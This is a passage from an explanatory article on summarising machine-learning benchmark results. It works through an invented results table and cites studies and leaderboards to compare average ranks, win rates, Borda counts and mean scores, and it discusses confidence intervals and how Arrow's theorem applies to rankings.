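# Comparing methods across several benchmarks with few runs: average ranks and confidence intervals

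## What is being compared, and what a results table contains

A comparison study in machine learning tests several methods on the same tasks and reports which does best. A method can be an algorithm, a training recipe, a way of prompting a model, or a whole model. A good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a method works well in general, so researchers usually use several benchmarks. If the method needs an underlying language model, they often try more than one of those too. They also repeat each combination a few times, because both the training of models and the answers models give involve chance. The result is a table with dozens of scores, which many papers condense into one number per method. A common choice is the average rank, the mean of the method's positions across the table, where 1 is best.

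### Methods, benchmarks, backbones and runs

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the simple method behind it, which is to split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers do what they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. MMLU, an often-quoted benchmark, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, according to Hardt's essay of the same title.

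The scoring rule matters as much as the questions. Pavão observes in *How to judge a competition* that the final order of methods is usually very sensitive to it. For example, if 95 of 100 patients in a medical test set are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time, but it scores only 50% under a rule that gives the healthy group and the sick group equal weight.

Terminology varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) calls a set of tests an "evaluation" and all the evaluations that a model goes through together a "testing run". Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that others call a single set of tests a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" only for the whole activity.

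A *backbone* is the base model to which a method is applied. *Habitats* (2026) presents a system that evolves objectives for AI agents and tests it with three Gemini models, holding the prompts, evolutionary settings and training budgets fixed. The system's specialist agents ended with near-perfect quality scores on all three backbones, but their behaviour stayed much more diverse with Gemini 4 Argon than with the other two. A score therefore describes a method *on a particular backbone*, and a paper with results from only one backbone has no evidence about the others. In a study that compares models to find the best one, the models are the methods rather than the backbones.

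Each combination of a benchmark and a backbone is a *cell*, and every method gets one score per cell. For example, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compares six inference backends, the software packages that run a trained model and produce its output. It tests them on four benchmarks with five models, so its table has twenty cells with six scores in each. The model weights, prompts, numerical precision and hardware stayed the same throughout.

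DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.47% on a set of school maths problems with the reference backend and 61.87% with another called Ollama. Much of that gap came from a default setting in Ollama that penalises repeated words. Switching the penalty off raised the model's score by 11.67 points. If a paper had tested its own method with one backend and a rival's with the other, it would have attributed the difference between backends to the method.

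A *run* is one complete repetition of the procedure, and what the procedure includes differs from study to study. In the *Habitats* experiment, each of the three runs per backbone evolved a new population over 30 generations, so each run repeated the training. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also has three runs per backbone, but involves no training between runs. Each run applies a finished agent called HYVE, which tries to explain what parts of a neural network do, to the same 31 tasks. Both papers report a mean followed by "±" and a standard deviation, but only the standard deviation in the *Habitats* experiment includes variation from training.

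Repeated runs measure only the variation caused by whatever changes between them. Pape and colleagues ran every configuration twelve times, each with a different seed (the number that starts a program's random number generator), but made the model choose its most probable next word every time. On the maths, science and coding benchmarks, most backends returned the same score in all twelve runs. Yet on the science benchmark, the model Qwen3 4B scored 38.89% with the backend llama.cpp and 35.86% with the reference backend, a difference of six questions out of 198. Twelve identical scores therefore show that a result is repeatable on one backend, but they don't measure how much it varies between backends.

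### Why papers reduce the table to one number

Six methods and twenty cells give 120 scores, and usually no method wins in every cell. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, gives an example in which three algorithms compete on five datasets. Algorithm A comes first once and second four times, while algorithm B comes first twice and third three times. B has more wins, but A has the better average rank. Readers could look at the full list and decide for themselves, but researchers who propose a new method want to name an overall winner.

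Averaging raw scores across benchmarks often makes no sense. Painsky gives the example of two datasets with typical errors of about 0.1 and about 100, where the dataset with the smaller errors has almost no effect on a plain average. The problem is worse when the benchmarks use different units. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares image models on tasks whose metrics include the overlap between predicted and true regions, where higher is better, and the size of the prediction error, where lower is better. Adding these scores would produce a meaningless number. A method's ranks on the benchmarks can be averaged in either case, so the paper reports an average rank, though it acknowledges that "nuance can be lost" when such rankings are viewed in isolation.

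There is also empirical support for giving more weight to the order of models than to their scores. In the same essay, Hardt describes how researchers trained the main image-recognition models of the 2010s from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, whereas accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt does not extend this finding to present-day language models, which developers train on different and largely unknown data, or to rankings that merge many tasks into one. An average rank over several benchmarks is a merged ranking, so the stability of single-task rankings is not evidence that average ranks are stable.

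### An invented results table

Suppose a team compares four methods, A, B, C and D, for further training a language model. It applies each method to two backbones, X and Y, and tests the resulting models on three benchmarks, one each for maths, code and safety. Each combination of backbone and benchmark is a cell, so there are six cells. Each method gets three runs in every cell. In each run, the team trains the backbone afresh and the resulting model answers all the questions again. This gives 72 scores, which the team averages over the three runs and prints as 24 means. All scores are percentages, and higher is better on every benchmark, including safety.

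| Benchmark | Backbone | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | X | 62 | 61 | 55 | 50 |
| Maths | Y | 71 | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| Code | X | 48 | 47 | 40 | 39 |
| Code | Y | 55 | 54 | 50 | 45 |
| Safety | X | 60 | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Safety | Y | 64 | 84 | 78 | 71 |

Assume also that the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 2 points in every cell. Real tables are less regular, but the regularity of this example makes calculations easy to follow by hand.

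Method A is one point ahead of B in all four maths and code cells. On safety, A is behind every other method, and 20 points behind B with either backbone.

### The statistical terms

The *mean* of several scores is their sum divided by how many there are. If the three runs of method A on maths with backbone X gave 60, 62 and 64, the table shows their mean, 62.

The *standard deviation* measures how far single scores typically lie from the mean. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by the number of scores minus one, and taking the square root. For 60, 62 and 64, the squares are 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. Dividing by 2 gives 4, and the square root is 2. One is subtracted because the distances are measured from the mean of the same three scores rather than from the unknown true mean. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison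 in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains that anyone who knows the mean and two of the scores can work out the third, so only two of the distances are free to vary.

The *standard error* of a mean is the standard deviation the mean would have if the whole study were repeated many times. It is estimated by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of scores. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 1.15 points for three runs and 0.58 for twelve. More runs shrink the standard error, but the standard deviation settles towards a fixed value because individual runs vary as much as before. An unlabelled "±" in a table can be either the standard deviation or the standard error. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, complains that many authors report the standard error because it is smaller and makes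 their data look less variable.

A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, built by a procedure that contains the true value in a stated share of repetitions. Habibzadeh's worked example is a blood-sugar survey of 36 people with a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is 30 divided by 6, or 5, and the 95% interval runs two standard errors to either side, from 96 to 116. (The factor of two suits samples of about this size or larger; three runs need a bigger one.)

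*Coverage* is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. If a thousand teams each sampled their own 36 people and computed a valid 95% interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true mean. Habibzadeh describes the result as being "95% confident" that the true mean lies between 96 and 116, a common wording that is easy to misread. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the long series of intervals, not any one of them.

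A *hypothesis test* measures how far the data lie from what a specific claim about the true values predicts. The claim is usually the *null hypothesis* that there is no difference. The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least that far away if the claim, and every other assumption in the calculation, were correct. Suppose the measured scores of two methods differ by 3 points and the standard error of this difference is 1.5, so the difference is two standard errors from zero. If the methods were truly equal and the errors followed a normal distribution, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about 4.6% of repetitions. The p-value is therefore 0.046, just under the customary threshold of 0.05, below which papers call a result "statistically significant".

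Tests and confidence intervals come from the same calculation. Greenland and colleagues describe the 95% interval as the set of all effect sizes that a test would not reject at 0.05. For the two methods, the interval runs from 0.06 to 5.94 points, which narrowly excludes zero.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the methods are equal, so a p-value of 0.046 does not mean that there is a 4.6% chance that they are. It also assumes, among other things, that nobody picked this comparison out of many because it looked good. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found widespread errors of interpretation in every group. Showing people intervals instead of p-values prevented some of the errors,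 but error rates remained high.

### Three questions about the table

*Which method is best on this table?* Chance plays no part in this question, because the 24 means are fixed. Answering it requires deciding how to weigh a cell where A leads by 1 point against one where A trails by 20, and whether two safety cells should count for half as much as four maths and code cells. Every way of summarising a table depends on such a decision, whether or not the paper mentions it.

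Whether the winner would win again if the team reran everything on the same questions, benchmarks and backbones depends on the size of its lead relative to the standard deviation across runs. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a 1-point lead is small and a 20-point lead is large. The HYVE experiment has examples of both situations. In the share of tasks solved, Gemini averaged 0.86 and Claude 0.72, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05 over three runs. In the accuracy of the labels that the agent assigns, Claude led by only 0.78 to 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each, so new runs could more easily bring the two level.

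Part of the uncertainty about whether a result would hold on other benchmarks arises within a single benchmark, because its questions are a selection. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

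Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses two fictional models to show how much the number of questions affects a score's standard error. A score of 65.5% on a maths benchmark of 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points, while a score of 83.6% on a coding benchmark of 164 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points. Miller criticises papers for putting the highest number in bold without checking whether the lead exceeds such errors. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 public leaderboards and found that on 12 of them, the tasks could not separate the top model from at least one other.

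Painsky points out that a statistically significant lead on the datasets at hand does not imply a win on a future one. More runs would not change this, because the team could run every cell a hundred times and would still have tested only maths, code and safety. A method's rank can also move a long way between datasets. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) compares ways of having a language model rewrite search queries. One of them, MUGI, was among the best methods on some datasets and close to the bottom on others, with every language model the researchers tested.

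## How average rank is computed and what it leaves out

An average rank is the mean of a method's ranks over all cells. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, write out the usual rule for ties. A method's rank in a cell is

1 + (number of methods with a better score) + ½ × (number of other methods with the same score).

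Tied methods each get the average of the places they occupy, so two methods that tie for first both get rank 1.5, and the next method gets rank 3. The ranks in a cell therefore always have the same total, which for four methods is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

In the invented table, A comes first in all four maths and code cells and last in both safety cells, so its average rank is (4 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 6 = 2.00. B comes second four times and first twice, which gives 10 / 6 = 1.67. C averages 2.67 and D averages 3.67. B therefore has the best average rank, although A comes first in twice as many cells.

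The cells need not have equal weight. *HERO* (2026) presents a model for analysing tissue images and ranks it against others on 71 metrics from several benchmark suites. One suite supplies 39 of the metrics and another only 3, so the paper gives each suite the same weight to keep the largest from dominating the result. HERO had the best average rank, 2.61, and the runner-up had 3.04.

Weighting also changes the result in the invented table. If maths and code together count for one half and safety for the other, A's average rank becomes (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 and C's becomes (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5, so A no longer leads C.

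### Win rates and Borda counts

Some leaderboards instead report a *mean win rate*, which is the share of the other methods that a method beats in a cell, averaged over all cells. Others use the *Borda count*, a voting rule. Each cell is treated as a ballot, and a method gets one point for every method ranked below it there.

All three summaries contain the same information if the table is complete. Suppose there are *k* methods and one of them has rank *r* in some cell. It has *k* − 1 opponents. By the formula above, *r* − 1 of them beat it, with a tie counting as half. It therefore beats the remaining (*k* − 1) − (*r* − 1) = *k* − *r*, again with ties as halves. This number is its Borda count for the cell. Dividing by *k* − 1 gives its win rate there, and averaging over the cells gives

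mean win rate = (*k* − average rank) / (*k* − 1).

For A, this is (4 − 2) / 3 = 0.67. Since *k* is the same for every method, average rank, win rate and Borda count all put the methods in the same order. The mean score can give a different order, as it does here for A and C.

| Method | Ranks in the six cells | Average rank | Borda count, all cells | Mean win rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
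| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.00 | 12 | 0.67 | 60.0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.67 | 14 | 0.78 | 66.0 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.67 | 8 | 0.44 | 60.7 |
| D | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.67 | 2 | 0.11 | 55.8 |

The equivalence depends on counting a tie as half a win, which not every definition does. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, count a tie as a full win, so they state the equivalence only for tables without ties.

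Painsky criticises average rank because the usually negligible gap between 21st and 25th place counts as much as the gap between first and fifth. The same criticism applies to the Borda count, which Painsky mentions as a classic way of weighting the places, because Borda points fall by exactly one from each place to the next.

An average rank is hard to interpret without knowing how many methods were ranked. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) lists results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets for models that make predictions from tables of data. The best method, TabFM, has an average rank of 4.31 among 37 methods, which corresponds to a win rate of 0.91. A has a better average rank, 2.00, but a lower win rate, 0.67, because it was compared with fewer methods. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026) reports average ranks of 3.42, 4.83 and 7.4 for one model on three suites of datasets. These figures are comparable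 only if each suite's ranking includes about the same number of models.

Prominent leaderboards have used both alternatives. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical vectors, uses the Borda count, according to Gordienko and colleagues. HELM, a family of language-model leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), used mean win rate, but its later leaderboards, including the one in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), use mean scores.

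### Why researchers use ranks

Ranks can be averaged across tasks without first converting the scores to a common scale. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three systems and six tasks in which adding up the scores produces exactly the opposite order from adding up the ranks, mostly because one task has much larger scores than the others. Multiplying every score on a task by 100 would change the total scores but none of the ranks.

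A single extreme score also has limited influence, because no method can rank better than first or worse than last. Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and replaced the scores on some tasks with ones that reversed the true order. When they ranked systems by mean score, changing two to five tasks put more than three quarters of all pairs of systems in the wrong order, depending on how much the systems really differed. When they applied the Borda count first to the questions within each task and then to the tasks, it took ten or eleven changed tasks to reach the same error.

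Gordienko and colleagues found a related advantage when they calculated how many tasks a developer would have to cheat on, by including them in a model's training data, to bring the model to the top of a leaderboard. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when models were ranked by mean score and 22 when they were ranked by mean win rate. A perfect score on a task where the model was weak raises its mean score a lot, but its win rate on that task stops rising once the model is in first place. The calculation makes cheating look easier than it is under both rules, because it assumes that training on a task always leads to a perfect score.

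### The size of a lead

Because average rank limits the effect of extreme scores, it may not reflect a large drop in performance. If A's safety scores fell from 60 and 64 to zero, its mean score would drop from 60.0 to 39.3, but its average rank would stay at 2.00 because A is already last in those two cells.

In direct comparisons between A and B, a lead of 1 point and a lead of 20 points both count as one win, so A wins four of the six comparisons. B's large lead on safety puts it three places ahead of A there only because C and D score between them.

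This can affect a conclusion, as it does when comparing A with C. A has the better average rank, 2.00 against 2.67, but the lower mean score, 60.0 against 60.7. On maths and code, A leads C by 5 to 8 points per cell, or 25 points in total. On safety, it trails by 15 and 14 points, or 29 in total. Neither summary shows whether a point of safety is worth as much as a point of maths, but only the mean score depends on the size of the differences.

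Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which one method has a 90% chance of losing to another by a trivial amount and a 10% chance of winning by a large one. Many people would prefer the first method, yet the second gets a much better average rank.

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine language models on 35 benchmarks of medical work, shows a similar disagreement between win rate and mean score. In the abstract, DeepSeek R1 ranks first with a win rate of 66%, followed by o3-mini with 64%. In the full table, o3-mini has the higher mean score, 0.77 against 0.75, which the researchers attribute to its strong results on clinical decision support benchmarks.

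The win rates also make the models look further apart than the scores do. They run from 0.66 for DeepSeek R1 down to 0.24 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' mean scores run only from 0.77 to 0.67. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash have win rates of 0.57 and 0.42 but mean scores of 0.73 and 0.70. A model that often loses by a small margin gets a low win rate even if its answers are almost as good.

Average rank can make small differences in accuracy look large. The model in *OrionMoE-v1.0* has a mean accuracy of 84.7% on a suite of 181 datasets, one percentage point below the leader's 85.7%, but its average rank of 4.83 suggests that several models are clearly better.

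Average ranks also don't show whether any of the methods is good. If every method in the invented table lost 30 points in every cell, the average ranks would stay the same. In *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026) compare ways of extending a language model to more languages by training small add-on components while leaving the original model unchanged. They report all comparisons as average ranks and note that these do not show how large the differences are.

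In the paper's main comparison of six methods, MOELoRA has the best average rank on reading comprehension, 2.04. However, the paper's overall finding is that this kind of training consistently makes reading comprehension worse. MOELoRA may therefore rank first only because it reduced reading comprehension the least, but the ranking cannot show this because it does not include the original model.

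### Near ties

Even a small lead counts for a whole place, so small changes in the scores can change the ranks a lot. Suppose B gained 2 points, the standard deviation of a single run, in each of the four maths and code cells. B would be first in every cell, with an average rank of 1.00. A's average rank would worsen from 2.00 to 2.67, level with C's, although none of A's scores had changed. B's mean score would rise only from 66.0 to 67.3.

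Large leaderboards contain many such near ties. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, ranks several dozen language models by mean win rate. Two of the compressed versions of Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking, which store the model's weights with fewer bits, have win rates of 0.5601 and 0.5591, just above the original's 0.5587. Compression saves memory and is not meant to improve a model's answers, so the order of these three is probably due to chance.

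HELM Long Context, a leaderboard that Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, provides another example. In one of its tasks, models must find a particular passage in a long conversation. Palmyra X5 scored 0.256, and the next three models scored 0.216, 0.215 and 0.214. Palmyra X5's lead of 0.040 counts as one place in the ranking, the same as each gap of 0.001 between the models below it.

### Even and uneven methods

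A has an average rank of 2.00 because it is first in four cells and last in two. A method that came second in all six cells would have the same average. Average rank doesn't distinguish between the two, though the difference would matter to a team that needs a safe model.

HELM Long Context contains a real example. Stanford CRFM ordered the eleven models in its table by mean score, but the printed scores are enough to work out the average ranks. Three models tie at exactly 6.1:

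| Model | Questions on short passages | Questions that combine passages | Multiple choice on a novel | Summary of a novel | Finding a passage in a conversation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 5 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 7 | 3.5 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 1 | 7 | 6.1 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ranks in the middle on every task. Nova Premier ranks second at multiple-choice questions about a novel but ninth at summarising one. Llama 4 Scout ranks first at summarising and is mediocre or poor at everything else. Because the three models have identical average ranks, someone who wants summaries can't use those averages to choose between them.

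The leading methods in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison differ in the same way. MOELoRA and AdaMoE have nearly the same overall average rank, 2.68 and 2.72. But AdaMoE's averages on the four benchmarks all lie between 2.62 and 2.83, while MOELoRA's range from 2.04 on reading comprehension to 3.32 on translation data, where it comes fifth out of six.

Mean scores can also hide a poor result on one task. *Position* (2026), a paper about how benchmark results lose their value over time, ranks models both by mean score and by their score on their weakest task. On one HELM leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fifth by mean score but twelfth by weakest task, because it scored only 0.28 on olympiad mathematics. On another leaderboard, with 54 models, none of the top five by mean score were in the top five by weakest task.

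### Missing scores

The formula for average rank requires a score for every method in every cell. When scores are missing, the winner can depend on the rule for handling them, which many readers would never notice. Suppose the team had never tested A on safety. Averaging over the four remaining cells would give A a perfect 1.00, because its worst results would be missing. Removing the safety cells for every method would also put A first, with B at 2.00. Placing A last wherever it has no score would leave it at 2.00, behind B's 1.67.

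Missing results for one method can also change the other methods' average ranks. If C had no safety scores, A would move from fourth to third in both safety cells, and its average rank would improve to 1.67, equal to B's.

Researchers often deal with missing results by dropping datasets or methods until the table is complete. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, whose running example is time series classification, kept 108 of the 128 datasets in a standard archive. Fifteen of the excluded datasets contain series of different lengths or with missing values, so the ranks reflect performance on tidier data than a user may have. *OrionMoE-v1.0* instead ranks only the models that completed a whole suite. Srivastava and colleagues studied eight methods but limited their main comparison to the six they had tested at every setting.

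### Why HELM moved to mean scores

Gordienko and colleagues explain that the first HELM leaderboards used mean win rate because their tasks had different metrics. In March 2025 Stanford CRFM released HELM Capabilities, which ranks models by mean score. Stanford CRFM said it made the change because a mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, and because small changes in scores can reverse ranks.

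Switching to mean scores was practical because the scores were easy to put on one scale. Four of the five tasks in HELM Capabilities have an accuracy between 0 and 1, and the developers converted the fifth from a scale of 1 to 10. HELM Long Context and HELM Arabic also use mean scores, but *MedHELM*, which is built on HELM, still presented win rates first in May 2025.

Mean scores brought back the problems that ranks avoid. In HELM Long Context, scores for summarising a novel range only from 0.110 to 0.176, while those for answering questions on short passages range from 0.56 to 0.88. The summarising task therefore has little effect on the mean, and Llama 4 Scout comes eighth overall despite scoring highest on that task.

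The choice of measure also affects the order near the top. GPT-4.1 is first by either measure. By mean score, GPT-4.1 mini is second (0.530) and Llama 4 Maverick is fifth (0.519). By average rank, Maverick is second (3.8) and GPT-4.1 mini is fifth (4.5).

A high score on one task can decide first place. Gemini 2.0 Flash led HELM Capabilities by 0.679 to 0.674, and Stanford CRFM attributes the lead mainly to the model's high score on olympiad mathematics. Other models were best on the remaining four tasks.

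According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. Later work still uses average ranks, including *HERO* (September 2026) and the comparison by Srivastava and colleagues (November 2026).

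## How adding or removing methods changes the order

The order of methods A and B should depend only on how those two perform, so adding a third method to the table should not change it. Voting theorists call this requirement *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Two Criteria for Performance Analysis of Optimization Algorithms* (2024) gives a version that can be checked on a results table by deleting all the other methods and their data, repeating the analysis, and seeing whether the comparison of the remaining two stays the same. Average rank fails this test, but mean score passes because a method's mean depends only on its own scores.

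### The calculation with two, three and four methods

Suppose the invented table contained only A and B. A would rank first in the four maths and code cells and second in the two safety cells, so its average rank would be (4 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 6 = 1.33. B's would be (4 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 1.67, so A would lead.

Adding C doesn't change the ranks of A and B in maths and code, because C scores below both. On safety, C scores below B but above A, so A drops to third place. A's average rank becomes (4 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 6 = 1.67, level with B's. D also scores between B and A on safety, so adding it moves A down to fourth place there. B then has the best average rank, even though neither A's nor B's scores have changed.

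| Methods ranked together | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.33 | 1.67 | – | – |
| A, B, C | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 | – |
| A, B, C, D | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 |

Leaving ties aside, a new method Z raises A's average rank by the share of cells in which Z beats A, and raises B's by the share in which Z beats B. If Z beats both of them in a cell, or neither, the gap between A and B does not move. Only the cells where Z lands between them matter:

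change in (A's average rank − B's average rank) = share of cells with the order B, Z, A − share of cells with the order A, Z, B.

C and D each rank between B and A in two of the six cells, always with B ahead of A. Each therefore moves the gap in average rank by 2/6, or 0.33, in B's favour.

### Variants and baselines

Authors can shift the order in this way without meaning to. Suppose the team that invented A adds a fifth row for a simplified version, to show that the missing component matters. The simplified version scores half a point below A in every cell. Because A leads B by only one point in maths and code, the new row ranks between them in all four of those cells and pushes B from second place to third. B's average rank worsens from 1.67 to 2.33, while A's stays at 2.00, so A is ahead of B again.

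Adding a variant that is slightly worse than its original on every benchmark can never push the original down, but it can push down rivals that score just below the original. The choice of baselines also affects the order. If the team had left out C and D because it considered them outdated, A would also have come first.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues produced such reversals with published results for time series classifiers. InceptionTime had a better average rank than DrCIF when the comparison included ResNet, but DrCIF moved ahead when the researchers replaced ResNet with STSF. ResNet is a weaker method of the same type as InceptionTime, and STSF is a weaker method of the same type as DrCIF, so InceptionTime and DrCIF each did better when the comparison included the weaker method of the same type.

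They also simulated weak variants of classifiers by mixing a classifier's accuracies with those of a poorer one. Replacing a weakened TS-CHIEF with a weakened DrCIF moved the real DrCIF ahead of the real TS-CHIEF. They warn of "both inadvertent and intentional manipulation". Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, also criticise significance tests on average ranks because the result for two methods depends on which other methods are included.

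Adding a model can also change the order of language models already ranked. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU's high school world history questions by accuracy, speed and length in bytes, and averaged the three ranks. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it worsened Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. *Beyond Arrow* reports reversals of this kind in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

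### How often an added method changes the order

These examples show that reversals are possible, but the researchers searched for them. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) added systems at random instead. They started with two random systems from a leaderboard, added the others one by one, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already included. They repeated this 50 times.

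On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks with 30 systems, the order under the Borda count changed about 8 times over 28 additions. On its successor SuperGLUE, with 22 systems, it changed about 5 times over 20 additions. Average rank gives the same order as the Borda count, so its order would have changed just as often. The order under mean score never changed. These systems are outdated, and the rates could differ for current models.

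In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate, including three from HELM and seven from HEIM, its counterpart for image generators. For each benchmark, they ranked the top 20% of models among themselves, then searched the remaining 80% for the set of models that would change this ranking most when added.

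On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by at least half the possible distance. In a group of 13 top models, as on the HELM benchmarks, that is at least six places. The search method is approximate, so even larger changes may be possible. An honest author who adds a few baselines would normally change the order much less, but a dishonest author could cause changes this large by choosing which methods to include.

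### Arrow's theorem

A better formula based on ranks would not solve the problem completely. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. It covers every rule that uses only the order of the models on each task and combines these orders into one overall ranking. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

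- **No dictator.** There is no single task that always decides the overall order by itself.
- **Agreement counts.** A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two models depends only on which of them is ahead on each task.
- **Any results allowed.** The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

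Average rank meets every condition except independence.

The most obvious way to achieve independence is *pairwise majority*, which compares methods two at a time and places the one that wins more cells above the other. In the invented table, A beats each of the other methods by four cells to two, so it comes first whether or not C and D are included. However, pairwise majority does not always produce a ranking.

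*Beyond Arrow* gives an example from MMLU's formal logic questions, where the voters are three metrics rather than three tasks. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model beats one of the others and loses to the third, so no order fits all three comparisons. The researchers tried different sets of three models and three metrics, and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

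Rofin and colleagues note that independence may be an unrealistic demand because it takes no account of options that are nearly interchangeable. The invented table also gives a reason to let other methods affect the order. B's large lead over A on safety counts for more than one place only because C and D fall between them. The other methods therefore provide a rough measure of the size of a lead, but that measure depends on which methods the team happened to include.

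*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) argues that there is nothing to measure a score against if it can't be compared with scores on other datasets or with other methods' scores on the same dataset. The paper therefore requires scores to be comparable across datasets. This makes it possible to order two methods independently of which others are included, but it rules out many tables that mix different kinds of scores.

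### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem does not apply to mean scores, because they use the size of the differences between models as well as their order. Mean scores have a different weakness, which Zhang and Hardt tested on seven benchmarks. They imagined replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores closer together, which reduces the task's influence on the mean, but it should not change the models' order on the task.

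In the invented table, C leads A by 60.7 to 60.0 on mean score. If random answers replaced half of the answers to the safety questions, C's total advantage there would fall from 29 points to 14.5, less than A's 25-point advantage on maths and code. A would then move ahead of C, although no rank in any cell would change. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, Zhang and Hardt found that such changes could move one of the top 100 models by about 45 places, even with at least half of the answers on every task unchanged.

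They then asked which benchmarks are most easily disturbed. Their measure of *diversity* is the extent to which tasks disagree about the order of the models. For *n* tasks and *m* models, it is

diversity = 1 − 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)),

where *S* is found by adding up each model's ranks over all tasks, subtracting the average of these totals, squaring the differences and summing the squares. Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random. In the invented table, with cells as tasks, the rank totals are 12, 10, 16 and 22, with an average of 15. *S* is therefore 9 + 25 + 1 + 49 = 84, and the diversity is 1 − 1008/2160 = 0.53.

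More diverse benchmarks were also less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs whose order could be reversed was 0.96 for benchmarks based on mean scores and 0.61 for those based on win rates. Zhang and Hardt suggest that the second figure is lower partly because they had to estimate missing scores. They observed this trade-off but did not prove it; their theorem is a benchmark version of Arrow's result. The pattern makes sense, because if every task put the methods in the same order, a new method would rank between A and B on every task or on none. It could widen the gap between their average ranks but never reverse their order. Researchers add varied benchmarks to make a comparison more informative, but that variety also makes the average ranks depend more on which methods are included.

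### When a consistent ranking is possible

A rule that violates Arrow's conditions for some conceivable set of results may still work for the results that researchers actually get. *Beyond Arrow* therefore drops the demand that a rule must work for every combination of rankings. It identifies three patterns, any one of which guarantees that pairwise majority produces a consistent ranking and meets the other conditions. (For the first two, the guarantee requires an odd number of voters.)

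- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can be arranged along a line, for example by size, so that each voter has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models contains a group that each voter places either entirely above or entirely below the rest.
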